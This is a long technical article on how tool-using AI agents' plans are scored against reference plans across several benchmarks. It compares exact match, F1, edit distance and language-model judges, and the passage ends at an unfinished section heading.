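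Some benchmarks test plans written in words. In UltraTool, the benchmark from *Planning, Creation, Usage*, a model breaks a request into numbered steps and sub-steps before it receives any tools. For the gold-and-shares request, it might plan to find the price of gold, the price of an Amazon share and the exchange rate, then work out the total.

Other benchmarks compare sequences of calls, such as M, S, X. *RestGPT* (Song, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) used this form for RestBench, a set of requests to a film database and a music player.

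A plan can also be a graph. In *TaskBench* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023), each tool is a node, and an edge connects two tools when one depends on the other.

The form of the reference plan limits what a benchmark can express. A graph can leave independent lookups such as M and S unordered, whereas a sequence has to put one before the other.

### Two plans for one request

Suppose the reference plan is M, S, X. Plan A calls S, M, X. It fetches the same three numbers and leads to the same total, so it is just as good. Plan B calls M and S and then stops, so it has no exchange rate and can't give an answer in yuan.

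Exact match scores a plan 1 if it is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise. Plans A and B both score 0, Plan A because its order differs from the reference and Plan B because it is missing a tool.

Node F1 ignores order. It combines the share of the plan's tools that are in the reference with the share of the reference's tools that are in the plan. If P is the set of tools in the plan and R the set in the reference,

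node F1 = 2 × |P ∩ R| / (|P| + |R|)

Plan A scores 2 × 3 / (3 + 3) = 1, and Plan B scores 2 × 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.8.

Edge F1 applies the same formula to links instead of tools, and a link matches only if both tools and the direction are right. If every pair of consecutive calls counts as a link, the reference has M→S and S→X. Plan A has S→M and M→X, neither of which is in the reference, so it scores 0. Plan B has only M→S, which is in the reference, so it scores 2 × 1 / (1 + 2) = 0.67.

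Normalised edit distance is the number of calls that must be added, removed or replaced to turn the plan into the reference, divided by the length of the longer plan. It ranges from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Plan A needs two replacements and scores 2/3, while Plan B needs one addition and scores 1/3.

RestBench's correct path rate is the share of requests for which the agent makes all the reference calls in the right order, possibly with other calls in between. Neither plan meets this condition.

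The T-Eval benchmark (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2023) pairs the plan's steps with the reference's and finds the longest series of paired steps that follows the reference's order. This series has two steps in both Plan A (S, X or M, X) and Plan B (M, S). The table gives its length as a share of the reference's length.

| Measure | Plan A: S, M, X (works) | Plan B: M, S (fails) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
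| Node F1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Edge F1, consecutive calls | 0 | 0.67 |
| Normalised edit distance (lower is better) | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Reference as a subsequence | 0 | 0 |
| Longest correctly ordered series | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Only node F1 ranks the working plan higher. Edge F1 and edit distance rank the failing plan higher, and the other three rank them equally. The details of a formula can change these results. If edit distance counted swapping two neighbouring calls as one change, the plans would tie. If the ordered series were scored as an F1, which also takes the plan's own length into account, Plan B would score higher, at 0.80 to 0.67.

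Longer plans have the same problem. If a task needs six independent lookups, a plan that makes all of them in reverse order has an edge F1 of 0, while a plan that omits the last one scores 0.89.

### Linking only what depends on something

The penalty on Plan A disappears if links represent real dependencies. The three lookups don't depend on one another, but the arithmetic depends on all three results. If we treat the arithmetic as a fourth tool, a calculator C, the reference has the links M→C, S→C and X→C. Plan A followed by C has the same links and scores 1, while Plan B followed by C has two of the three and scores 0.80. Plan A, the better plan, now scores higher and would also pass an exact graph match.

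Without the calculator, neither plan would have any links to compare, so edge F1 could not reflect that X is missing. An evaluator therefore also needs node F1.

A reference sequence can over-specify a plan, as one of RestBench's examples shows. The user wants a playlist of three Mariah Carey songs. The reference plan searches for songs, fetches the user's profile, creates the playlist and adds the songs. Creating the playlist requires the user's ID from the profile, and adding songs requires both the playlist and the search results. The search can come at any point before the last step, so there are three valid orders. All three have the same dependency graph, but RestBench's reference allows only one of them.

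Drawing such a graph requires knowing which tools' outputs can serve as inputs to other tools. In two of TaskBench's three domains, Shen and colleagues used data types to decide this, allowing a link from one tool to another if the first produced the kind of data the second takes in, such as text or images. There were 225 possible links among the 23 tools based on AI models from the Hugging Face platform, and 449 among the 40 multimedia tools.

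In the third domain, which covers everyday services such as web search and shopping, a link means only that one call comes after another. Any of the domain's 40 tools can follow any other, so there are 40 × 39 = 1,560 possible links.

To make each reference plan, the researchers sampled part of one of these graphs and had GPT-4 write a request to fit it, much as ToolBench's developers picked tools first and then wrote requests for them. GPT-4 then filled in the steps and their inputs. Automatic checks compared its output with the sampled part, and human experts reviewed the requests. TaskBench has 17,331 requests. The table shows GPT-4's scores, multiplied by 100, on requests whose reference plan is a simple chain and on those whose reference plan branches.

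| Domain | Node F1, chain | Node F1, branching | Edge F1, chain | Edge F1, branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 80.8 | 82.9 | 55.7 | 56.4 |
| Multimedia | 89.7 | 92.3 | 69.3 | 71.6 |
| Everyday services | 97.1 | 96.4 | 83.5 | 42.0 |

GPT-4 scored highest in all three domains, and every model was worse at predicting links than tools. Shen and colleagues conclude that understanding how tools relate is more complex than identifying them.

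The bottom row suggests that part of the difficulty lies in the references. On branching requests for everyday services, GPT-4 picked nearly all the right tools, but its edge F1 was half what it was on chains. Edge F1 fell for all ten models in the comparison, by roughly half or more for nine of them, although no model's node F1 fell by more than six points. GPT-4 showed no such drop in the domains where links follow the flow of data. This is probably because errands that pass no data between them can be done in many orders, and the reference records only one. The models may also have written plain chains where the reference branches, but that would not harm the user if the calls don't depend on each other.

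The references have other faults. Three experts rated 50 of the samples from 1 to 5 on whether the graph of calls would fulfil the request, and the average was 3.66. Models must therefore lose some points because the references are flawed. Shen and colleagues also report a strong correlation between their scores and human evaluations, which is good evidence that the scores separate strong models from weak ones, but weaker evidence that the score for any single plan is correct.

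### Matching steps by meaning

Plans written in words are also hard to compare because two people rarely describe a step in the same way. TaskBench also asks models to describe their steps in words, and scores the descriptions with ROUGE, which counts the words and word sequences shared with the reference steps. "Find what an ounce of gold costs" and "look up the bullion price" can describe the same step, but they share no words and would score zero.

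T-Eval instead compares the meanings of steps. A small neural network called Sentence-BERT measures how similar each step in the plan is to each step in the reference, and a matching algorithm pairs as many similar steps as it can. T-Eval then looks for the longest correctly ordered series of paired steps. This helps when tools are interchangeable. A call to X2, the unlabelled exchange-rate tool, reads much like a call to X, so T-Eval may well pair the two, whereas node F1 would count X2 as wrong. But T-Eval could also mistakenly pair a call for the euro rate with a call for the yuan rate, because their wording is just as similar.

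T-Eval's reference plans use only 15 tools. GPT-3.5 wrote requests, each for two or three of these tools, and GPT-4 refined them. Three copies of GPT-3.5 then solved each request as planner, executor and reviewer. Human annotators kept 553 of the 1,500 solutions as reference plans, which average 5.8 calls each.

Each model wrote its plans once as plain text and once in JSON, a strict format that programs can read. The table shows some of the planning scores, out of 100.

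| Model | Plain text | JSON |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.9 | 86.7 |
| Claude 2 | 87.1 | 84.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 86.6 | 86.6 |
| Qwen-72B | 85.1 | 73.4 |
| WizardLM-70B | 81.5 | 42.7 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 47.0 | 9.1 |
| Vicuna-7B | 13.4 | 47.8 |

For the weaker models, the output format affects the score as much as planning ability does. WizardLM-70B lost almost half its score when it had to write its plan in JSON instead of plain text, though its planning ability was presumably the same. Vicuna-7B did far better in JSON. Chen and colleagues included the plain-text version because a low JSON score alone is weak evidence of poor planning when a model can't produce the format.

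GPT-3.5 scored within about two points of GPT-4 on planning but 19 points lower on judging whether a tool's response had achieved its goal. It may have had some advantage in planning because it also generated the reference plans, and a model is likely to order steps similarly from one run to the next.

Comparing scores from different papers is not safe either. When a different team, Chen and colleagues, reran T-Eval for *ToLeaP* in 2025, LLaMA2-7B scored 37.7 for plain-text plans, nine points below its original score, while its JSON score was again 9. They also tested newer small models, including the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, which scored 81.2 in JSON, close to GPT-4's score from 2023.

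UltraTool uses GPT-4 as a judge instead of a matching formula. GPT-4 receives the request, the model's plan and the reference plan, and scores the model's plan from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness, executability, syntactic soundness, structural rationality and efficiency, along with an overall score. Such a judge can infer that the order of the lookups doesn't matter, so it could accept Plan A, but it could also give Plan A a lower score for differing from the reference.

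The original requests come from specialists in 22 domains, and GPT-4 wrote broader and more complex versions of them. GPT-4 also wrote the reference plans, starting without a fixed list of tools so that each plan would follow from the request. Six experts then removed redundant steps from the plans and added missing ones. The benchmark has 5,824 examples, of which 1,000 form the test set.

On the English version, the planning scores of 14 models ranged from 60.2 to 74.1 out of 100, with GPT-4 at the top. The models differed much more at choosing tools. LLaMA2-7B scored 65.4 for planning but chose the right tool for every step in 0.7% of the examples, compared with 79.3% for GPT-4. The researchers attribute the gap between planning and the later stages partly to JSON, which the planning test doesn't require. The judge may also give high scores to any fluent list of steps. Smaller models did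 well on syntactic soundness and clearly worse on the other five qualities.

To test GPT-4 as a judge, human experts marked 140 of the same outputs, and their marks correlated closely with GPT-4's. But the experts also had the reference plans, so the agreement doesn't show that either they or GPT-4 would recognise a good plan that differs from the reference. GPT-4 also wrote the reference plans and scored highest when it judged the outputs, which is a concern even if its marks are fair.

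### Plans made beforehand and plans made on the way

TaskBench, UltraTool and T-Eval's planning test require a complete plan before any step runs. This makes scoring easy, but it doesn't suit RestGPT, Song and colleagues' agent, which plans one step at a time. Its planner writes the next sub-task in words, a second component picks an API for it, and a third calls the API and extracts the useful part of the response. The planner receives this result before writing the next sub-task, and can trigger another attempt if the last one was inadequate.

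The trajectory of such an agent may include retries and detours. Exact match would fail almost any run with a retry. Such runs can still pass under the subsequence rule, so it is a sensible choice for RestBench. Song and colleagues compare paths because many answers go out of date. The director of the top trending film changes from week to week, but the path is still to get the list of trending films and then the credits of the top one.

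Because the rule does not penalize extra calls, an agent that called every API in every order would pass every test. The rule can also produce odd results for independent calls. Plan A fails, but an agent that calls S, M, S, X passes, because looking up the share price a second time puts M, S and X in the right order. Song and colleagues therefore also report how many more calls an agent makes than the reference does. RestGPT averaged 0.55 extra calls on film requests and 0.25 on music requests.

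RestBench has 100 requests for the film database and 57 for the music player, and most need two or three calls. Six experts wrote the requests and their reference paths, and two others verified that each request was solvable and its path correct. Human evaluators decided whether each result fulfilled the request. The table gives the share of requests with a correct path and the share that were fulfilled.

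| Method | Films: correct path | Films: success | Music: correct path | Music: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan written first | 33.0% | 29.0% | 36.4% | 14.5% |
| ReAct | 57.0% | 44.0% | 49.1% | 54.5% |
| RestGPT with ChatGPT | 65.0% | 68.0% | 72.3% | 69.1% |
| RestGPT | 79.0% | 75.0% | 74.5% | 72.7% |

ReAct is a widely used method in which a model alternates between reasoning and calling tools. Here it used the same component for making calls as RestGPT, so the difference between their two rows comes from RestGPT's separate planner. Both did better than the method that wrote the whole plan first and could not adjust it, but other differences between the systems may also have contributed to that gap.

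The correctness of the path often doesn't match the outcome. When the plan came first, at least 60% of the music requests with a correct path still failed, because a model can call the right APIs in the right order and still give them the wrong inputs or misread the response. ReAct, however, succeeded on more music requests than it had correct paths for, so at least 5% of the requests must have succeeded by a route that the experts did not record. The same happened with ChatGPT on at least three of the 100 film requests. These figures are minimums because the number of requests with both a correct path and a successful outcome can't be worked out from the totals.

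### One step at a time or a whole run

When a model has to produce a whole run, one early mistake can spoil every later step. T-Eval's other tests avoid this by giving the model the correct history up to some point and asking only for the next thought, tool or set of inputs. Each question uses the correct history, whatever the model answered before. This method turned the 553 solutions into 23,305 test cases. The tests also use recorded responses instead of live services, so an outage or a price change can't affect the score.

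A model can score well on single steps and still do poorly on whole runs. GPT-4 chose the right next tool 86.6% of the time when answering in JSON. If a task needed six calls and errors were independent and could not be corrected, GPT-4 would choose all six tools correctly in only 42% of runs (0.866⁶). Real agents may do better because they can notice a mistake and try again, or worse because an early wrong result can mislead them later. An evaluation that restores the correct history before each step cannot capture either effect.

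Restoring the history also doesn't remove the problem of order. Suppose the reference plan is M, S, X, but a model tends to make the calls in the order S, M, X. Its first call, S, is marked wrong. The evaluator then supplies M as the first call, and the model gives S and X, both correct, so it scores 2/3. A model that would stop after M and S also scores 2/3, but only this second model leaves the user without an answer.

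Chen and colleagues compared T-Eval with a test of whole runs in which GPT-4 chose between a model's answer and GPT-3.5's. The two tests ranked the models similarly overall. But Qwen-7B won 52% of its comparisons with GPT-3.5, although it averaged 59.5 on T-Eval and GPT-3.5 averaged 84.0. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that judging whole answers is sometimes inaccurate. It could also mean that T-Eval takes off points for departures from the format or the reference that don't affect the answer.

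### TRAJECT-Bench and later work

*TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025), a newer benchmark, deals with Plan A directly by storing plans with independent calls as unordered sets and plans whose calls feed one another as chains. Three independent lookups would therefore match exactly in any order. Mixed plans, such as the playlist request, fit neither form because only some of their calls depend on others. The researchers left more complex graphs to future work.

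The benchmark has 1,228 tools from ten domains and 5,670 requests, most of which need three to about ten tools. A language model proposed the sets of independent calls. For the chains, the researchers drew a graph of which outputs could feed which inputs, then built templates by hand. They also removed duplicate tools so that each request would have one clear answer, which makes the scores more trustworthy but the pool of tools less realistic.

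Each set of independent calls comes with two requests. The simple one states the task directly, such as sorting hotels by review score, while the hard one only implies it, for example by asking for hotels with a good record. "Exact match" here compares only the names of the tools, so a call with the wrong city still counts as a match. "Inclusion" is the share of the reference tools that the model used. A language model judges whether the final answer matches the reference answer.

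| Model | Simple: exact match | Hard: exact match | Hard: inclusion | Hard: correct answer | Chains: exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1% | 44.2% | 65.2% | 49.8% | 80.7% |
| Claude 4 | 84.6% | 44.5% | 66.8% | 51.7% | 81.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 83.3% | 43.9% | 66.9% | 45.8% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 81.7% | 15.5% | 58.9% | 38.0% | 69.3% |
| Claude 3.7 | 67.6% | 13.5% | 55.4% | 24.6% | 58.3% |

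These models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better. Scores fell as plans included more tools, most steeply between three and five. Common errors were confusing similar tools, ignoring what inputs a tool takes, and making unnecessary calls. For a question about airports in Zurich, one model also fetched the codes of every airport. An extra call like this makes the plan fail exact match even if the answer is right.

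He and colleagues attribute the fall on hard requests to models missing what indirect language implies. That is surely part of the cause, but a vaguer request also allows more plans. The researchers fixed the reference before writing either version, so a tool that fits another sense of "a good record" would still count as wrong. GPT-5 mini's results fit this explanation. On simple requests, its answers were correct about as often as its tools matched the reference. On hard ones, it answered 38.0% correctly but matched the reference tools exactly on only 15.5%, so it answered at least 22.5% of the requests correctly with a different set of tools. Some of those answers may have come from the model's memory, or from the right tools plus an extra one.

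He and colleagues also had Claude 4 judge how well each plan would solve the request, without seeing a reference plan. Its average score out of ten was close to ten times the exact-match rate for nearly every model, and they conclude that the judge is a good substitute for exact match. But for GPT-5 mini on hard requests, the judge's average was only 1.7, even though 38% of the answers were correct. Since its scores follow exact match so closely, the judge may be similarly strict.

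Planning during the task helped most when the agent also had to find its tools. With ReAct and a single search at the start, Claude 4 matched the reference plan on 3.1% of the hard requests. When it searched again before each step, it matched the reference on 47.2%. The user's indirect wording made a poor search query, and the agent could write better queries once it had worked out what it needed.

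*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) notes that TRAJECT-Bench mainly tests plans written in one go with every tool definition in the prompt. The paper turns the benchmark's hard requests into interactive tasks, in which an agent has to find tools through a search function before it can call them and may need several attempts to make a correct call. Exact match over the whole run makes little sense here, because it would penalize an agent for failed attempts even if it later recovered.

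Developers now also compare plans with reference plans in ordinary software development. Apple's *ToolCallEvaluator*, for developers using Xcode 27, checks an agent's tool calls against an expected trajectory. A developer who writes the expected trajectory for a particular app can at least make sure that the order of its calls matters.

Reference plans are also used to train agents, so an arbitrary order can affect what an agent learns as well as its score. *PhGPO* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trains agents for tasks with many tool calls, using a method modelled on how ants follow the scent left on successful paths. The method first teaches a model to predict the next tool in the reference. It then reinforces the steps from one tool to the next in successful runs, more strongly when the run matches the reference more closely. On three benchmarks, including TRAJECT-Bench, the trained agents'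 runs matched the references more closely on complex tasks. This training is useful when the reference order reflects real dependencies, but when the order is arbitrary, the agent learns to prefer M, S, X to S, M, X, and its plan accuracy rises without any benefit to the user.

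## Why one reference plan can misjudge a good plan

A low score against a single reference plan doesn't show that a plan is bad if three conditions hold: many tasks have several valid plans, the benchmark's developers record only one of them for each task, and matching formulas deduct marks for any departure from it.

A high exact-match score is still informative, because a plan that exactly matches a sound reference has the right tools in a workable order. Showing that a single reference can give good plans low scores also doesn't show how often this happens. The error is small if models that find a valid plan nearly always find the recorded one. If every model loses about the same number of marks, their ranking stays the same. How far these conditions hold differs a lot between benchmarks.

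### Ways a good plan can differ

The reference plan for the gold-and-shares request is M, S, X, where M is the metal price, S is the share price and X is the exchange rate. The table lists six other plans that lead to the right total, with their scores on three of the matching measures.

| Departure | Plan | Exact match | Node F1 | Reference as a subsequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different order | S, M, X | 0 | 1 | 0 |
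| Substitute tool | M, S, X2 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Finer steps | T, M, S, X, where T looks up Amazon's ticker symbol | 0 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Coarser steps | P, a portfolio tool that values gold and shares in yuan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Extra check | M, S, X, X2, to compare two exchange rates | 0 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Recovery from an error | M, S, X, X2, because X returned an error | 0 | 0.86 | 1 |

All six plans fail exact match. Node F1 can give partial credit, but it scores the plan with the substitute tool and the plan with the portfolio tool lower than a plan that stops after M and S without finding an exchange rate, which gets 0.80.

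The last two plans make the same calls for different reasons, so we can distinguish them only by looking at the tools' responses. The subsequence rule passes the recovery plan because M, S and X appear in order, even though the call to X failed. It would also pass an agent that gave up after that error.

The plan that uses the portfolio tool scores worst, though it may be the best. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) created this situation on purpose. They took 106 tasks that five strong models had all planned correctly, gave every tool a price, and added composite tools that did the work of two or three steps for less, along with overpriced and redundant tools as traps. The original plans still worked but were no longer the cheapest. Gemini 3 Pro planned 91.2% of the tasks correctly at the lowest average cost (12.5 units), while Claude Sonnet 4.5 planned 82.5%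 correctly at the highest (15.4). Scoring models against the original plans would have penalised them for every saving they found.

Extra calls are harder to score fairly, because some are sensible checks and others are waste. In another test, Sun and colleagues added tools that looked relevant but were useless for the task, such as one that fetches a company's logo during an analysis of its shares. GPT-5's share of correct complete plans fell from 77.3% to 55.4%. But the judge is instructed to count any use of such a tool as an error, even if the rest of the plan works, so the drop includes plans that were only wasteful as well as plans that failed.

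A fixed reference plan can't show how well a model recovers when a tool fails, because the plan's author assumes that every tool works. Sun and colleagues tested recovery with 300 cases in which a tool fails and a replacement is available. GPT-5 switched to the replacement in 76% of them and tried some other tool in 17%. The researchers count a switch to any reasonable tool as correct, but scoring against a reference plan written for working tools would mark it as a mistake.

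### Too many plans to list

Qin and colleagues left reference plans out of ToolBench's test because they considered it "infeasible to annotate a fixed ground-truth solution path" for each request. Qu and colleagues' survey still cites their paper, *ToolLLM*, for comparing a plan with a reference plan, perhaps because ToolBench's training data includes recorded solutions.

Counting the valid plans for a request supports Qin and colleagues. The three lookups in the gold-and-shares request can go in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders, and allowing X2 in place of X doubles this to 12. A request with six independent lookups and one substitute for each has 720 possible orders and 64 combinations of tools, which gives 46,080 valid plans. Optional checks and retries make the number unlimited.

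No annotator could write out all 46,080 of these plans, but one line can describe them: "Make six lookups in any order, using either of two tools for each." The number of plans is therefore a stronger argument against listing complete plans than against describing what they have in common.

### Adding alternatives that people have checked

In *m&m's*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured how much a fuller answer key changes the scores on a benchmark with 33 tools for text, images and audio. Its test set has 882 requests that each need one to three tools. The researchers sampled tools that fit together, had GPT-4 write a request for them, and used a rule-based program to write the reference plan. Three people then judged whether each plan solved its request, and the researchers kept only the plans that all three approved. On average, pairs of judges agreed on about 76% of the plans, so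 people often disagree about whether a plan is valid.

To find alternatives, code searched for other ways to get from a tool's type of input to its type of output, and GPT-4 suggested tools with the same function. People removed the unsuitable alternatives, and code combined the rest into complete plans. For example, one reference plan classifies an image and then generates text about it. Its three alternatives replace classification with image captioning, visual question answering or object detection.

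The table shows how often each model's list of tools matched the reference plan, and how often it matched either the reference or an alternative. The models wrote the whole plan at once.

| Model | Reference plan only | With alternatives | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 72.4% | 1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 59.6% | 62.8% | 3.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 45.8% | 49.9% | 4.1 |
| Gemini Pro | 41.8% | 45.6% | 3.7 |
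| Llama-2-13B | 11.9% | 13.3% | 1.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.2% | 5.0% | 0.8 |

Using a single reference plan distorted the results only slightly on this benchmark. Accepting alternative plans raised scores by 0 to 4.65 points across the set-ups that Ma and colleagues tried. It didn't change the ranking in the table, and the alternatives account for only about 6% of GPT-4's failures.

The benchmark's design allows few alternative plans, however. Its plans are short sequences in which one tool's output usually becomes the next tool's input, so most of them can't be reordered. The tool pool is small, and few of the tools do the same job. GPT-4 also wrote each request to fit the reference plan, so the wording favours that plan. A company with several search tools and several ways to look up a customer would probably see good plans misjudged more often.

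The list of alternatives also has errors, because people approved each substitute for a tool in general, not for each request. A caption can replace a classification when the user wants to know what animal is in a picture, but a caption that says only "a dog" doesn't help a user who asks for the breed. The list also leaves out extra checks and recovery. The gains could therefore be too high for some requests and too low for others.

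How inputs were compared mattered far more than the choice of tools. GPT-4's accuracy was only about 15% when a plan also had to match the reference's inputs exactly, but it rose above 40% when Ma and colleagues accepted any text that implied the reference text. Many of these inputs are free text, such as a description for an image generator, and two good descriptions of the same picture rarely use the same words. Developers worried about unfair marks on a benchmark like this one should check the inputs first.

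### Computing the valid plans

Developers who build the whole environment can use code to find the valid plans. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this for 327 tasks in an invented retail business with 1,665 tools. Each tool takes certain types of information and returns others. For example, a tool might take the names of a product and a store and return whether the product is in stock. Each task specifies which types the agent knows at the start and which it has to find.

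Code can then trace the sequences of calls that lead from the starting information to the target. Liu and colleagues discarded tasks that had no such sequence, or whose shortest sequence had fewer than five different calls. They grade an agent on its final answer and check that the answer came from a tool, so any valid sequence earns full marks.

The computed routes also let the researchers test how agents recover. They blocked tools on some routes by replacing them with tools that gave an error message, returned a wrong value without warning, or did something related but different. They always left at least one route open. GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of the tasks with nothing blocked, about 30% when only one route was left, and 11.4% when that route was the longest. If the researchers had recorded only one plan, they could not have run this test fairly, because they wouldn't have known whether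 a task was still solvable after they blocked a tool.

This method works only in a closed and fully specified world. Liu and colleagues' tools read from one database with fixed values, so two tools that return an order's status will return the same result, but two real exchange-rate services may update at different times and return slightly different rates. The types also describe only a tool's inputs and outputs, so they can't express that an agent allowed to look up addresses shouldn't look up this customer's.

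The tools in this world only return information, so a needless call can't do much harm. In a real shop, issuing a refund twice is much worse than checking an order's status twice. To compute valid plans for such a shop, developers would have to describe what every call changes as well as what it returns.

### Judges that treat the reference as an example

A language model acting as a judge can accept plans that nobody has listed. In Sun and colleagues' benchmark, the judge receives a reference plan, but its instructions describe that plan as just one valid solution. The judge must decide whether the model's own plan would work. A step in an unusual order counts as an error only if it has a real defect, such as relying on a result the agent doesn't have yet.

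Sun and colleagues compared several judges' verdicts with people's verdicts on the same 720 outputs. In the table, "precision" is the share of the plans a judge passed that people considered correct, and "recall" is the share of the plans people considered correct that the judge passed.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.2% | 90% | 97% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 89.6% | 90% | 92% |
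| GPT-5 | 88.6% | 93% | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Pro without the reference plan | 80.8% | 79% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.6% | 77% | 90% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 75.1% | 79% | 78% |

The three proprietary judges agreed with people on 78.6% to 92.2% of the outputs when they had the reference. Gemini 3 Pro passed fewer bad plans with the reference than without it, and also failed fewer good ones, even though the reference could have made it stricter about unusual plans. Seeing one way to solve the task probably makes it easier to spot what another plan has left out.

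The researchers also identified 54 "Correct but Different" plans, which people judged correct although they differed from the reference. Another 213 correct plans followed the reference. About a fifth of these correct plans were therefore different, and all of those would have failed an exact-match test. In *m&m's*, alternatives made up only 2% to 8% of the accepted plans from the four strongest models. The share may be higher in Sun and colleagues' benchmark partly because its tasks are long, averaging 12 steps.

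As judges, GPT-5 passed 96.3% of the 54 unusual plans, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 94.4% and Gemini 3 Pro passed 92.6%. All 54 plans were correct, so a judge that passed everything would score 100%. Claude's low precision suggests that leniency helped it here. Gemini 3 Pro failed four of these plans and four of the 213 ordinary ones. These counts are small, but they may reflect some remaining bias towards the reference.

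Model judges also tend to overrate plans. Gemini 3 Pro marked a higher share of plans correct than people did for ten of the twelve tested models. The gap was largest, at 8.3 points, for the model that people rated lowest, so the judge's scores understated the difference between weak and strong planners.

*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses separate judges instead of a reference plan to assess such things as the quality of the agent's plan and whether the agent followed it. The judges' agreement with people averaged 73.1% on a public set of agent runs and 82.3% on a company's internal set, though the internal set had only 17 runs.

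Splitting up the work helped the judges find errors. On the public test set, the specialised judges found 95% of the 281 errors that people had labelled and located 86%. A single general judge found at most 55%. These figures leave out false alarms, so a developer using the judges might still spend time on errors that aren't there.

Plan quality was one of the harder things to judge. The plan-quality judge found 52% of the relevant errors with handwritten instructions and 76% with automatically tuned ones. It was also the least consistent judge when the researchers repeated the same evaluation. Its definition of a good plan calls for the smallest set of sub-tasks, so an agent that adds a sensible check could lose marks even though its plan isn't compared with a reference plan.

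### Scoring a run by the evidence it gathered

Another approach is to wait until the agent has finished and then ask which of its calls it needed. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Answer*, do this with a method called TRACE. It stores every call, its input and its result in what they call an evidence bank. Once the agent has given a correct answer, a language model picks the smallest part of the evidence from which the answer follows. The efficiency score is

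efficiency = pieces of evidence needed / pieces of evidence gathered

An agent that calls M, S and X scores 3/3 in any order. If it also calls a news feed, it scores 3/4. X2 counts as much as X because the formula doesn't refer to any particular tool or plan.

TRACE also checks whether each of the agent's thoughts follows from evidence it already had, and whether the agent tries something sensible after a tool fails. If the agent relies on a fact from memory, the first check counts this as a hallucination even when the fact is true.

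To test TRACE, the researchers took reference runs from GTA, a benchmark whose requests often come with images, and reordered the calls wherever their dependencies allowed. The resulting runs were correct and efficient and differed only in order, so a perfect evaluator would give each a score of 100. The researchers compared TRACE with PIPA, an earlier method that scores how consistent each step is with the ones before it. The table shows the average scores with different language models as the evaluator.

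| Evaluator | TRACE | PIPA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.9 | 84.0 |
| o3-mini | 95.5 | 89.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94.3 | 83.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.1 | 24.9 |

PIPA's scores also varied more than TRACE's from one order to another. With Claude Sonnet 4, the standard deviation was 10.0 points for PIPA and 1.3 for TRACE. Kim and colleagues found that PIPA's scores fell when an agent had to handle several files in parallel. If an agent reads two unrelated receipts in turn, the second step doesn't follow from the first, although both are necessary.

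The comparison favours TRACE because its developers built the test and PIPA doesn't directly measure efficiency. A method that labelled every step necessary would also score 100 on runs that contain no wasted steps. A fairer test includes runs where the researchers inserted useless calls. On that test, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the evaluator, TRACE scored 94.6 and PIPA 84.5, a lead of 10 points instead of 21.

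A plain language-model judge without the evidence bank scored 86.1 on those runs, so the bank helped. But on similar runs made from the plans in *m&m's*, the plain judge scored 86.1 and TRACE 85.8. The evidence bank may help little when a plan is only a list of calls with no reasoning between them.

TRACE's efficiency score reflects only waste among the calls an agent made, so it doesn't penalize an agent for missing a shorter route with other tools. An agent that needed three lookups because it overlooked the portfolio tool would still score 1. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that finding the best route without a reference quickly becomes intractable as the number of tools grows.

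Necessary calls can also look like waste. Suppose an agent checks a customer's identity before it reveals an order's delivery date. The agent can get the date from the order record alone, so an evaluator applying the definition literally would mark the identity check as unnecessary and give a higher efficiency score to an agent that skipped it.

### What reference plans are good for

The identity check is the clearest case for using a reference plan. Suppose a shop requires its agent to verify a customer before issuing a refund. One agent verifies and then refunds, while another refunds and then verifies. Both call the same tools and leave the database in the same state, so node F1 and a check of the final result can't distinguish them. A score that accounts for order can, and it is right to penalize the second agent because its departure from the reference plan breaks the shop's rule.

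Matching also takes little compute and is repeatable. Once a reference exists, a program can compare thousands of plans with it and give the same plan the same score every time. A judge model has to process every plan, may score the same plan differently between runs, and can change when its provider updates it. Sun and colleagues list this last risk as a limitation of their benchmark and suggest Qwen3.5-397B as a judge that researchers can run themselves and keep fixed.

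Reference plans can take a lot of work to create, most of it at the start. Ma and colleagues generated 4,427 plans, of which only 1,565 were approved by all three reviewers. But a benchmark's developers do this work once, whereas everyone who uses a judge has to run it again for each evaluation.

A reference can also show where a plan went wrong. If the reference has an exchange-rate call and the plan has a news feed in its place, the developer knows which step to look at. Jia and colleagues' specialised judges can also locate errors, but they need careful instructions and examples from the system in question. When a valid plan differs from the reference, matching flags a fault that isn't there, so developers still have to read some of the plans marked as wrong.

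Replacing matching with a judge doesn't always make scores more accurate. Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge in Sun and colleagues' comparison, disagreed with people on about 8% of outputs. In *m&m's*, adding alternatives changed the verdict on less than 5% of plans. The two benchmarks are too different for a strict comparison, and the list of alternatives in *m&m's* is incomplete. Still, a judge could easily introduce more errors than it removes on short tasks with few substitutes, though it is much more useful on long tasks with many possible routes.

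Jia and colleagues cite a similar trade-off from *AgentRewardBench*, an earlier study of evaluators, in which fixed rules tend to understate how often agents succeed and language-model judges often overstate it. A team able to use both methods could accept the plans that match the reference and send only the others to a judge. The judge should have the reference as an example, given how much it helped Gemini 3 Pro.

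### Writing down required and forbidden steps

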